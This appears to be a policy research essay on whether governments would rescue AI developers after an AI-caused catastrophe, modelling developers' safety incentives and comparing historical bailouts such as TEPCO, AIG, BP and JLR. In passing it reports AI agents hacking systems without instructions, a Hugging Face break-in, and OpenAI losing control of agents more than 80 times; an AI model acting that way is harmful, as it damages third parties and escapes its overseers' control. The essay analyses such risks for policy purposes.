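Voters dislike bailouts, so a government that wanted to help AI companies after a catastrophe might avoid calling its help a bailout. *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992), by the law professor Cheryl Block, distinguishes two ways to rescue a troubled company. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives the company money or guarantees its loans. In a covert bailout, the government helps less visibly, for example by granting a tax break or choosing not to enforce a rule. Both can spare the owners the same loss, but voters are less likely to notice a covert bailout.

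The United States already has many of the tools for a rescue. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for data centre projects, including loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output in advance. Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* also describes a separate programme to promote exports of American AI, with access to federal loans and guarantees. These programmes subsidise a growing industry and were not designed to rescue companies that cause disasters, but officials could make them more generous after a disaster.

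A government loan guarantee could save an AI developer billions of dollars. Suppose a developer needs to borrow $50bn for five years after a catastrophe. Lenders want 12% interest, but would accept 5% if the government guaranteed the loan. The guarantee would save the developer $3.5bn a year, or $17.5bn over the five years, and the government would pay nothing unless the developer defaulted.

In the earlier model, owners who had counted on keeping that saving from the start would have had $182.5bn at stake instead of $200bn. They would have spent about $3.0bn a year on care rather than $3.2bn, and the yearly risk of catastrophe would have been 1.1% rather than 1%. One such measure only slightly weakens the incentive to take care, so a covert rescue would probably have to combine several to have the effect of a large overt one.

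On 12 November 2026, members of the White House's AI task force met to discuss cyberattacks carried out with AI and recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for such attacks. The recommendation may look like a covert bailout of AI developers, but accounts of the meeting differ on whom it was meant to help.

Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as being for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, because protections that were adequate a short time before might no longer be. Under the terms reported in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from a Washington research centre, agencies should allow at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, and should better protect operators of critical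 infrastructure from punishment. A report of the meeting by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, also mentions infrastructure providers that fear legal consequences if they come forward.

On these accounts, the main beneficiary would be a victim such as a hospital that an AI agent had broken into. A regulator might otherwise penalise the hospital for failing to protect its patients' records. The company that built the agent would get nothing directly.

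*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' summary of a Bloomberg report, says officials instead wanted to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents. Bloomberg saw this as a change of approach, because a month earlier the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and deal with incidents. Both versions may be partly right. At that meeting the task force also discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents, and an AI company can be the victim of an attack as well as the source of one.

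The relief is narrow even on the reading most favourable to developers. It is advice to federal agencies about regulatory penalties, initially for a year, and it doesn't stop victims from suing. Developers might gain indirectly, since a hospital that pays no fine has a smaller loss to recover from the company whose agent attacked it. But the hospital would also have less reason to improve its defences, so more attacks might succeed and the developer might face more claims. The clearest charity hazard in this advice is among the companies under attack, though they must at least report in good faith to get the relief.

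The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would affect AI developers more directly. It would protect them from civil suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless. The bill deals mainly with professional mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and was not written for catastrophes.

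In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, objects to a proposal by some senators to limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to take action against them.

Other senators want the opposite. A bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Existing law may not make clear who is responsible when an agent hacks someone without instructions (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). That uncertainty affects charity hazard too, because public relief for victims saves a developer money only if the developer would otherwise owe them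 compensation.

A legal cap on liability could weaken a developer's incentive to take care even more than the hope of a rescue does. In the earlier example, the hope of a rescue raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to about 1.7%. If a law instead capped the developer's liability at $50bn, the developer would spend only about $0.4bn a year on care, and the risk would be 4%. The cap would probably keep the developer solvent, so the government would have less need to rescue it. But the victims would bear the losses above $50bn, and the government would come under pressure to help them.

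## The case that AI companies would be left to fail or be punished

Using public money to rescue an AI company that had just caused a catastrophe would be unpopular. Some people also doubt that the company's survival would be important, because its rivals could serve its customers and new owners could run its models. If developers agree, they have little reason to count on a rescue, and charity hazard is weak.

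### Whether rivals could take over

Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that banks are a poor comparison for technology companies, which fail all the time. On this view, a technology company is mostly a group of talented people, and its failure is useful because it frees them to work elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft.

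The argument became prominent in November 2025, during a dispute over how OpenAI would pay for its data centres. On 5 November Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop". Such a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more, she said, according to Egypt Independent. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she answered "Exactly". Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she wrote late that evening that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had "muddied the point".

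The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His reason, quoted in Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, was that the country had at least five major developers and "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman posted the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*.

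Friar, Altman and Sacks were all talking about investment. Friar wanted cheaper loans for chips, and Altman opposed bailing out companies that "make bad business decisions or otherwise lose in the market". A company whose agents shut down a power grid might have been commercially successful until then, so Altman's statement might not cover it. Sacks's point that other companies could replace a failed one applies however that company fails, but nobody in the dispute made a promise about catastrophes.

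Altman's November post, in which he said what he wanted to happen, is also compatible with his remark to Tyler Cowen three weeks earlier, in October, that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. Charity hazard depends on what people expect the government to do, rather than on what they want it to do.

Even as a promise about investment, "no federal bailout" has limited value. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks had left his post by June 2026, when Trump was hinting that he liked the idea of public stakes in leading AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren had doubted the denials from the start. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she said that OpenAI had asked the administration on 27 October for loan guarantees or grants for its data centres. She suspected the company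 of entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to step in. Her evidence was mostly requests for subsidies, which companies make for many reasons.

When only one developer fails, its customers' ability to switch to rivals is still a good reason to expect no rescue. The main practical limit on switching is computing capacity. If the failed developer served 30% of the country's AI use and its rivals had spare capacity for 10%, they could take on a third of its customers immediately. The rest would have to wait until somebody reopened the failed developer's data centres.

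A catastrophe could also put the rivals out of action. Their models may have the same flaw if they were trained in the same way, or the authorities may order every developer to stop until somebody understands what went wrong. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair defence, but after a much worse accident it would also give a regulator a reason to suspend every major lab.

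In the earlier example of five developers, the damage was $60bn if one failed and $400bn if they all did. Sacks's argument works if one fails but has little bearing on the case where they all do. If all the American developers stopped, the nearest substitutes would probably be Chinese. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought that if officials regard winning the race with China as existential, public money for AI companies is the "natural endpoint".

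If the government itself had ordered the halt, though, it could rescue the industry by lifting the order. This would cost taxpayers nothing, and few voters would see it as a bailout. Developers who expected the government to lift the order quickly would have less to fear from a halt, and so less reason to avoid causing one.

### The fear of an "AI Three Mile Island"

A government might refuse to help because the public wanted the industry punished. Trout cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which led to a public and regulatory backlash that hurt profits across the American nuclear industry. Trout thinks AI developers face a similar risk, because an AI catastrophe would get enormous media coverage and much of the public is already pessimistic about AI.

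Developers share a reputation, so one company's carelessness could devastate all of them. Trout writes that, at worst, the industry could collapse into a new "AI winter", a long period of reduced funding and interest, and consumers might lose the benefits of AI for a generation. Even a government that wanted the industry to grow might have to hold it back under public pressure.

Trout concedes that this argument weakens the case for charity hazard. A bailout is less likely if a backlash is likely, because the two are "mutually exclusive to an extent". Trout still uses both to argue that developers take too little care. This is consistent if nobody knows which would follow a catastrophe, but giving more weight to one means giving less to the other.

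The earlier model of the government's decision can include anger as an extra cost of a rescue, A, so that the government rescues the industry only if D > C + R + A. In the earlier example, D was $400bn and the other costs came to $200bn, so ministers would refuse only if they would accept more than $200bn of damage to the country to avoid being seen to help the culprit. Anger might also reduce D, because customers who had already abandoned AI would lose less if the industry failed, although hospitals that could no longer work without AI would lose as much as before.

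Suppose a developer thinks public anger would reduce its chance of a rescue from 80% to 30%. It then has $170bn at stake instead of $120bn, so it spends $2.9bn a year on care rather than $2.2bn, and the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from about 1.7% to about 1.2%. Fines can't add much to this effect if the catastrophe already costs the company everything it owns. Prison sentences for managers could, and so could the loss of future profits, which the model leaves out.

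Fear of a backlash is also an imperfect deterrent, because much of the punishment would fall on other companies. If an accident cost each of five developers $50bn in future profits, the industry would lose $250bn, but the developer that caused it would count only its own $50bn. Trout expects developers to cut corners on safety for this reason.

Fear of a backlash also does little to restrain people who are sure that their model is safe, because they expect no accident and therefore neither a backlash nor a rescue. Trout applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take a step alone, whoever most underestimates the danger may take it, even if they all mean well.

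A backlash doesn't necessarily rule out a rescue, however, because a government can both help the industry and punish it. It might lend the industry money in the first week, when hospitals need its services, and pass harsh laws a year later. It might also rescue four developers and prosecute a fifth.

### California, Congress and the White House

State attorneys general responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and those of other states wrote to OpenAI about it. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

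California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

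California has good reason to protect the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so an industry's economic value does not always protect a company from punishment.

The fines he asked for are small, however. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count them differently. The court orders and the loss of profits could cost the company much more.

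The decision to rescue OpenAI after a catastrophe would rest mainly with the federal government, not with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The federal government has more money than a state and is responsible for national defence. A state could therefore sue a developer while the federal government was lending it money, and the developer might use some of that money to pay the state's penalties.

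Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law, but a catastrophe would presumably increase support for it. A lasting ban would destroy much of the future profit that a bailout might otherwise save for a developer's owners.

The White House has twice acted against a leading developer. The first case began as a contract dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

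The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that one was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a different law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing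 Bid*.

The second case was more abrupt. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the order did not specify the concern, Newsday reported.

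Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. They included major companies and government agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

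Neither case followed an accident, so they are poor evidence of how public anger would affect the government's response. But they suggest that Washington would sometimes harm a leading developer despite fears of losing to China, since it stopped the newest products of a $900bn company with almost no warning. It reversed the restrictions after only 18 days, however, which suggests that its willingness to do so is limited.

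A developer might conclude that its treatment after a catastrophe would depend as much on its relations with the president as on its importance. In that case, charity hazard would vary between companies. A company that had quarrelled with the White House would have little hope of a rescue, while a favoured rival might expect one and take more risks.

The June episode also shows that a government can restrict a company while keeping its service available to the customers the government cares about most. After a catastrophe, a government could fine the developer and force out its managers while hospitals and the armed forces kept using its models.

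Punishment would preserve the incentive to take care only if the owners lost enough. Suppose the government fined the $200bn developer in the earlier example $20bn, shielded it from the victims' other claims and kept buying its services. The fine would look huge, but the owners would keep nine-tenths of the company's value. In the earlier model, a developer that expected this would spend nothing on care.

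### Keeping the technology and replacing the owners

Even if the country could not do without a developer's models, it might not need the developer. A model is a very large file that can run in another company's data centres, and buyers can take over the chips and hire the staff. If the old owners got nothing from the sale, they would still have an incentive to prevent a catastrophe, as in the earlier theoretical model. This is perhaps the best argument against expecting charity hazard, because it works even if the industry is critical and every developer fails.

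A government might struggle to replace a failed AI developer's owners quickly enough. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, he said an urgent national security interest required immediate action. The Pentagon still allowed 180 days to remove the company's products, although it had contracts with three other leading developers. The work may have needed less time than the deadline allowed, but a hospital or grid operator could hardly go without its AI for even a few weeks after a catastrophe. The government might therefore have to support the failed developer under its old owners while it looked for a buyer, and the owners could use that time to bargain for a share of the sale proceeds.

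Staff may be harder to transfer than files. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so a sale that wiped out the owners would also wipe out part of the employees' savings. Some might leave for other companies when the government most needed people who understood the model. The government could pay them to stay, but some of the money might go to the people whose carelessness caused the accident. Changing the owners also would not repair a dangerous model.

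Security rules would narrow the choice of buyers and staff. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks, and a company that took over such work would need cleared staff and approved systems. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tom's Hardware. A similar order after a catastrophe would bar a buyer from using its foreign engineers on the model without permission, and would probably prevent foreign companies from bidding. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export-control law as unprecedented, so the courts might limit it.

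Few companies could afford to buy a leading AI developer. Its price would fall sharply after a catastrophe, but the buyer would still have to pay for the data centres and might fear inheriting the victims' claims. The most likely buyers are large technology companies, some of which develop AI themselves. If the catastrophe had damaged them too, or the authorities had halted the whole industry, they might be unable or unwilling to buy.

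The government could then take over the models. In his November 2025 post, Altman suggested that governments build and own a "strategic national reserve of computing power" for their own benefit rather than for private companies. A government with such a reserve could run a failed developer's models without first buying its data centres, although Altman was not writing about catastrophes. The government would still need the developer's engineers, and it would face political opposition. By June 2026 Sacks, who had promised there would be no bailout, was also warning against nationalisation.

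## What governments did after earlier disasters

Trout leaves open how often governments help a company after a disaster when somebody is clearly to blame. Six well-known cases give a partial answer. They differ in whether the company caused the harm and in how much the country needed the company.

American airlines in 2001 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 were attacked. The owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the oil company BP caused accidents and mostly had to cover the costs themselves. Governments rescued American banks in 2008 and the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, even though both got much of the blame. The banking crisis was a financial crash rather than an accident, but it is a useful comparison because it hurt millions of people who had taken no part in the banks' bets and because it includes the best-known refusal of a rescue.

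### Companies that were attacked

On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four airliners, killing nearly 3,000 people. The US government closed the country's airspace for two days, and many passengers avoided flying for months. US airlines lost about $8bn that year, although some had been losing money before the attacks.

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, a new US law gave airlines $5bn in cash that they did not have to repay and let them apply for guarantees on up to $10bn of loans. It also limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage, roughly $6bn for the four aircraft. The attacks had caused tens of billions of dollars of damage, so without that limit American and United, which had operated the flights, might have faced claims they could not pay.

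After the September 11 attacks, a taxpayer-funded federal fund paid about $7bn to the injured and to bereaved families, who gave up the right to sue the airlines in return. The hijackers were to blame for the deaths, but some families refused the money and sued the airlines, which were responsible for screening passengers at the time.

The government gave cash to the whole industry within a fortnight of the September 11 attacks, but its loan guarantees came on much tougher terms. The board that granted them took rights to buy shares in some of the airlines, and the law limited top managers' pay at any airline that used them. The board guaranteed only about $1.6bn of loans. In December 2002, when the emergency had passed and other airlines had empty seats, it turned down United, one of the largest airlines. United filed for bankruptcy within days. It kept flying throughout its three years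 in bankruptcy, although its shareholders lost everything.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its factories at the start of September 2025 after hackers broke into its computer systems. A criminal group claimed responsibility, though investigators later suspected Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9bn and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR (2025) reported £196m of costs from the attack in its accounts to the end of September, and JLR (2026) reported another £64m for the following quarter. Those costs exclude profit lost on cars it could not build.

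On 28 September the government announced that it would guarantee a commercial loan to JLR of up to £1.5bn, repayable over five years. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80% of the lenders' risk, according to the UK government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. At 80%, taxpayers could lose up to £1.2bn. In *Jaguar Land Rover*, a statement to Parliament, the minister McDonald (2025) said that the guarantee was in the national interest and that the state would receive a premium for the risk. The government took no shares in the company.

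The letters behind the decision show that a government may override its spending rules in an emergency. On 25 September the head of the state's export credit agency, UK Export Finance (2025), told the business secretary, Peter Kyle, that the guarantee fell outside the agency's normal criteria. He thought the risk was acceptable and the premium adequate, but that the guarantee would tie too much of the agency's money to one company at a very uncertain time. He would proceed only if Kyle instructed him to in writing. Kyle did so the next day, citing 34,000 jobs at JLR and 120,000 at its suppliers, according to GTR's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits*.

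JLR may not have needed the help, since it had arranged £2bn of private credit six days before the announcement. By November, suppliers were angry that JLR had not used the guaranteed loan (Jolly, 2025, *Suppliers angry as £1.5bn government support for JLR left untouched*). JLR had still not drawn the loan on 30 June 2026 (JLR, 2026). Kyle told MPs that JLR had asked for the guarantee and could decide when to use it (Beyond the Vote, 2025, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee*). When an MP asked in March 2026 how much had reached the supply chain, McDonald gave no figure (*Jaguar Land Rover*, 2026).

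Even an unused guarantee has some value, because suppliers and other lenders know the money is available. But ministers could not have known in September how much it would help. They had to decide while the factories were idle, and a mistaken refusal must have seemed much more harmful than an unnecessary guarantee.

The guarantee raised the same worry as flood relief. Jamie MacColl, a cybersecurity researcher, warned that companies might now see no need to buy cyber insurance or invest in security, according to RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025). Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, called it an "unfortunate precedent" because the government had acted without clear criteria, TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework* reports. But the terms give companies little reason to neglect security in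 the hope of similar treatment. JLR still bore £260m of direct costs and lost about five weeks of production, and it would have to repay anything it borrowed.

### Companies that caused the accident and paid

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear harm to people's health. A presidential commission blamed the operators' training, the design of the control room, the company and the nuclear regulator.

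The plant belonged to General Public Utilities (GPU), which sold electricity in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1bn, far more than GPU's insurance covered. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor proposed splitting the remaining $760m. GPU and its customers would pay $245m, other electricity companies $190m, the federal government $190m, insurers $90m and the two states $45m. The federal share took the form of research spending, so few people would have called it a bailout.

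GPU paid its shareholders no dividend for about seven years, and the regulator kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985. But the company survived, partly because a group of banks kept lending to it and partly because Pennsylvania let it charge customers for the electricity it had to buy elsewhere. State officials considered revoking the right of GPU's local subsidiary to supply electricity but decided against it. GPU's customers had little choice of supplier, so they were in effect paying for a small rescue through their bills.

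BP's accident was much more expensive, eventually costing the company more than $60bn. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A federal judge later found BP grossly negligent and gave it two-thirds of the blame. The rig's owner and a contractor shared the rest.

American law limited an oil company's liability for the economic damage from a spill to $75m, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP could have spent years arguing that the limit applied, but under pressure from the White House it agreed in June 2010 to put $20bn into a fund for claims. It stopped its dividend for the rest of the year, and its chief executive left. BP later pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and the government barred it from new federal contracts for more than a year.

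BP relied on the government's emergency response, but the government also depended on BP, because it had no equipment of its own for sealing a well a mile under water. The Justice Department still announced a criminal investigation six weeks before BP capped the well. That counts against the idea that an AI developer would be safe from punishment while only its own staff could stop its agents. But BP was in no danger of running out of money, so the government could threaten it without losing the engineers it needed.

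BP expected the spill to reduce its tax bills by about $10bn, because companies can deduct most of the costs of a spill from their profits. The deduction probably did little to discourage care, even though it looks like a covert bailout, because a company can also deduct what it spends on precautions. At a tax rate of 30%, a dollar of damage and a dollar of prevention each cost the company 70 cents after tax, so the deduction doesn't change the choice between them.

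### Companies at fault that governments rescued

American banks had borrowed heavily, often for only days at a time, to buy investments backed by home loans. When house prices fell, the banks' lenders became afraid of losing their money. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent almost $30bn to help a rival buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Many investors concluded that the Federal Reserve would also help rescue other failing banks.

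The US government did not rescue Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600bn of debts, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its shareholders lost everything, and its lenders lost a large part of their money. Officials later said they had no legal power to save Lehman because it could not offer enough security for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball has disputed this, arguing that Lehman had enough security and that the decision was political.

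The policy of refusing bailouts lasted one day. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85bn to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments for banks around the world. In return the government took 79.9% of the company, charged a high rate of interest and replaced the chief executive. The government's commitments to AIG later reached about $182bn. AIG's trading partners, including Goldman Sachs, got their money in full. The government says it made a profit of about $23bn.

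The remaining banks got easier terms. The Treasury put about $245bn into them, starting with nine of the largest, some of which had not asked for the money. In return, it received shares that paid 5% a year but carried no ordinary voting rights, plus rights to buy ordinary shares later. Most of the banks' owners kept control, and many of the managers kept their jobs. The Treasury eventually got back about $275bn.

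A profit does not prove that the banks paid a fair price for the help. Three weeks before the Treasury announced its plan, the investor Warren Buffett charged Goldman Sachs 10% a year for similar shares. The Treasury then invested $10bn in Goldman at 5%, which cost the bank $500m a year less than Buffett's rate would have.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is the closest match to the case that worries Trout. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to Eco-Business' *Tepco under state control as government gets shares for cash*. The following year Reuters' *Japan to take over Tepco after Fukushima disaster* reported an estimated total cost of more than $100bn.

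Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator is liable for all the damage from an accident, even if the operator was not careless. The law makes an exception for exceptionally severe natural disasters, but the government declined to apply it to the 2011 Fukushima accident, so the plant's operator, TEPCO, owed far more than it had. TEPCO was also widely blamed. In 2012 a parliamentary commission called the accident man-made because TEPCO and its regulators had failed to act on warnings about tsunamis.

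The government saved TEPCO because nobody else could do its work. The company supplied almost 45 million people, and Business Recorder describes it as the sole provider of electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region. Reuters reported that, according to the minister in charge, TEPCO could not supply power reliably or pay compensation without public money. Another reason was the state's "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power, which is cited in Article 2 of the law that set up the rescue scheme (*Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act*, 2011, Japanese Law Translation). Governments that now promote AI may feel a similar obligation.

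In July 2012 a state-backed fund paid ¥1tn, about $12.5bn, for 50.11% of TEPCO's votes, with an option to raise its stake to 75.84%. The Japan Times' *Tepco to be nationalized on July 25 with 1 trillion transaction* (2012) set out the terms beforehand. The purchase brought total public support to about ¥3.5tn, and TEPCO's main lenders agreed to provide another ¥1tn, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco gets government bail-out*. The state had therefore provided or promised about ¥2.5tn while the old owners still held all the votes, and it did not take control until 16 months after the accident.

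In 2013 the Japanese government nearly doubled the interest-free loans available to TEPCO, to ¥9tn, and took on some clean-up costs that the company was originally supposed to pay, according to Scientific American's *Japanese Government to Bear More Fukushima Cleanup Costs*. If TEPCO would otherwise have paid 2% interest, borrowing the full ¥9tn interest-free would save it ¥180bn a year.

Fox News' *Japan nuke utility shareholders approve bailout* reported that TEPCO's shareholders approved the rescue at a meeting where the outgoing chairman told them the company needed taxpayers' money to avoid insolvency. Their shares had lost more than 90% of their value since the accident, but the government did not cancel them. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13tn, far more than they could raise, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

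The lenders did much better. In May 2011 Yukio Edano, then the government's chief spokesman, suggested that the banks forgive some of TEPCO's loans, but they did not. The company also had about ¥5tn of bonds. If it had gone bankrupt, the law required bondholders to be paid first, and the evacuees would have shared what was left. Keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy was a simple way to pay the victims in full, but it also meant repaying all the lenders.

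### The cases side by side

| Disaster and loss | At fault | Public help | Owners | Lenders | Managers | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979: $1bn clean-up | Company and regulator | $190m federal share of clean-up; higher customer bills | No dividend for about seven years | Repaid | A new company took over running the plant | About $70m in claims and legal costs, from insurers |
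| US airlines, 2001: nearly 3,000 deaths; airlines lost $8bn | Hijackers | $5bn cash; $1.6bn of loan guarantees; cap on liability | Most kept their shares; United's lost everything | Lost money in later bankruptcies | Pay limits at airlines with guaranteed loans | $7bn from taxpayers |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008: over $600bn of debts | Company | No rescue | Lost everything | Lost a large part | Lost their jobs | No compensation scheme |
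| AIG, 2008: needed up to $182bn | Company | Loans and share purchases | Kept about 20% at first, later 8% | Repaid | Chief executive replaced | No compensation scheme |
| Other US banks, 2008 | Banks, to varying degrees | $245bn for shares paying 5% | Most kept control | Mostly repaid | Many stayed | About $30bn of help for homeowners |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010: over $60bn | BP and two contractors | Emergency response, billed to BP | Shares fell by half, then partly recovered | Repaid | Chief executive left | Paid by BP |
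| Fukushima, 2011: over $100bn | TEPCO and regulators | ¥1tn for control; up to ¥9tn of interest-free loans | Lost over 90%, kept their shares | Repaid | Chairman and president replaced | Paid by TEPCO with public money |
| JLR, 2025: £1.9bn | Hackers | Guarantee on a £1.5bn loan, unused by mid-2026 | Kept everything | No loss | No penalty | No scheme for suppliers |

The table can't show how often rescues happen, because its cases are famous ones that make useful contrasts. A fair sample would include many companies that failed without attracting much attention, so rescues would look rarer. In 2013, for instance, a runaway oil train killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The small railway responsible had only C$25m of insurance and went bankrupt. Public money helped to clean up the town and a new owner took over the line, but nobody rescued the old owners.

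None of the companies developed AI either. Most had operated for decades, and governments knew roughly what would stop working if they closed. A government might know much less about what would stop working if an AI developer failed, and Lehman's collapse suggests that ministers who guess wrong may quickly reverse their decision.

### Whether importance counts for more than innocence

Being blameless was neither necessary for a rescue nor enough to get one. Governments rescued AIG, the banks and TEPCO, none of which was blameless. A few months before the attack on JLR, hackers caused the retailer Marks & Spencer an estimated £300m of lost profit, but the government gave it no loan guarantee. Shoppers could go elsewhere, and few suppliers faced ruin. Likewise, the victims' fund of 2001 excluded the victims of earlier terrorist attacks, some of them also by al-Qaida. Those victims were just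 as blameless, but their lawsuits did not threaten to bankrupt the airlines.

A company's importance explains these decisions better, if importance means how hard the company would be to replace within a few weeks. GPU and TEPCO were both electricity companies blamed for a nuclear accident. GPU could buy power from neighbouring utilities, but a collapse of TEPCO would have put Tokyo's electricity supply at risk. The comparison is imperfect, because TEPCO's accident cost about a hundred times as much and GPU could survive with modest help.

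The BP case is limited evidence about whether governments rescue guilty companies, because BP never needed a rescue. It was worth about $180bn before the spill and could pay a $60bn bill over many years. An AI developer with $200bn of assets that caused $1,000bn of harm would, like TEPCO, be unable to cover the damage itself.

People can also easily call a company critical just because a government saved it. Officials seem to have thought that markets could cope with Lehman's failure because investors had had six months to prepare, but they learned otherwise within days of its bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. A developer estimating its chance of a rescue would have to predict what ministers will believe during the emergency, which may differ from what they believe now.

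Whether a company was to blame had a clearer effect on the terms of its rescue. The airlines received cash and a cap on their liability, and JLR's owner gave up no shares. AIG and TEPCO, which were blamed, had to hand over control. An AI developer could perhaps hope for terms like the airlines' if terrorists had misused its model, but should expect terms closer to AIG's if it had lost control of its own agents.

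The big banks are the exception, because they shared the blame but got mild terms. That was probably because so many were in trouble at once and the Treasury wanted them all to accept. This fits the theory that a company does better when others fail with it.

### Backlash alongside rescue

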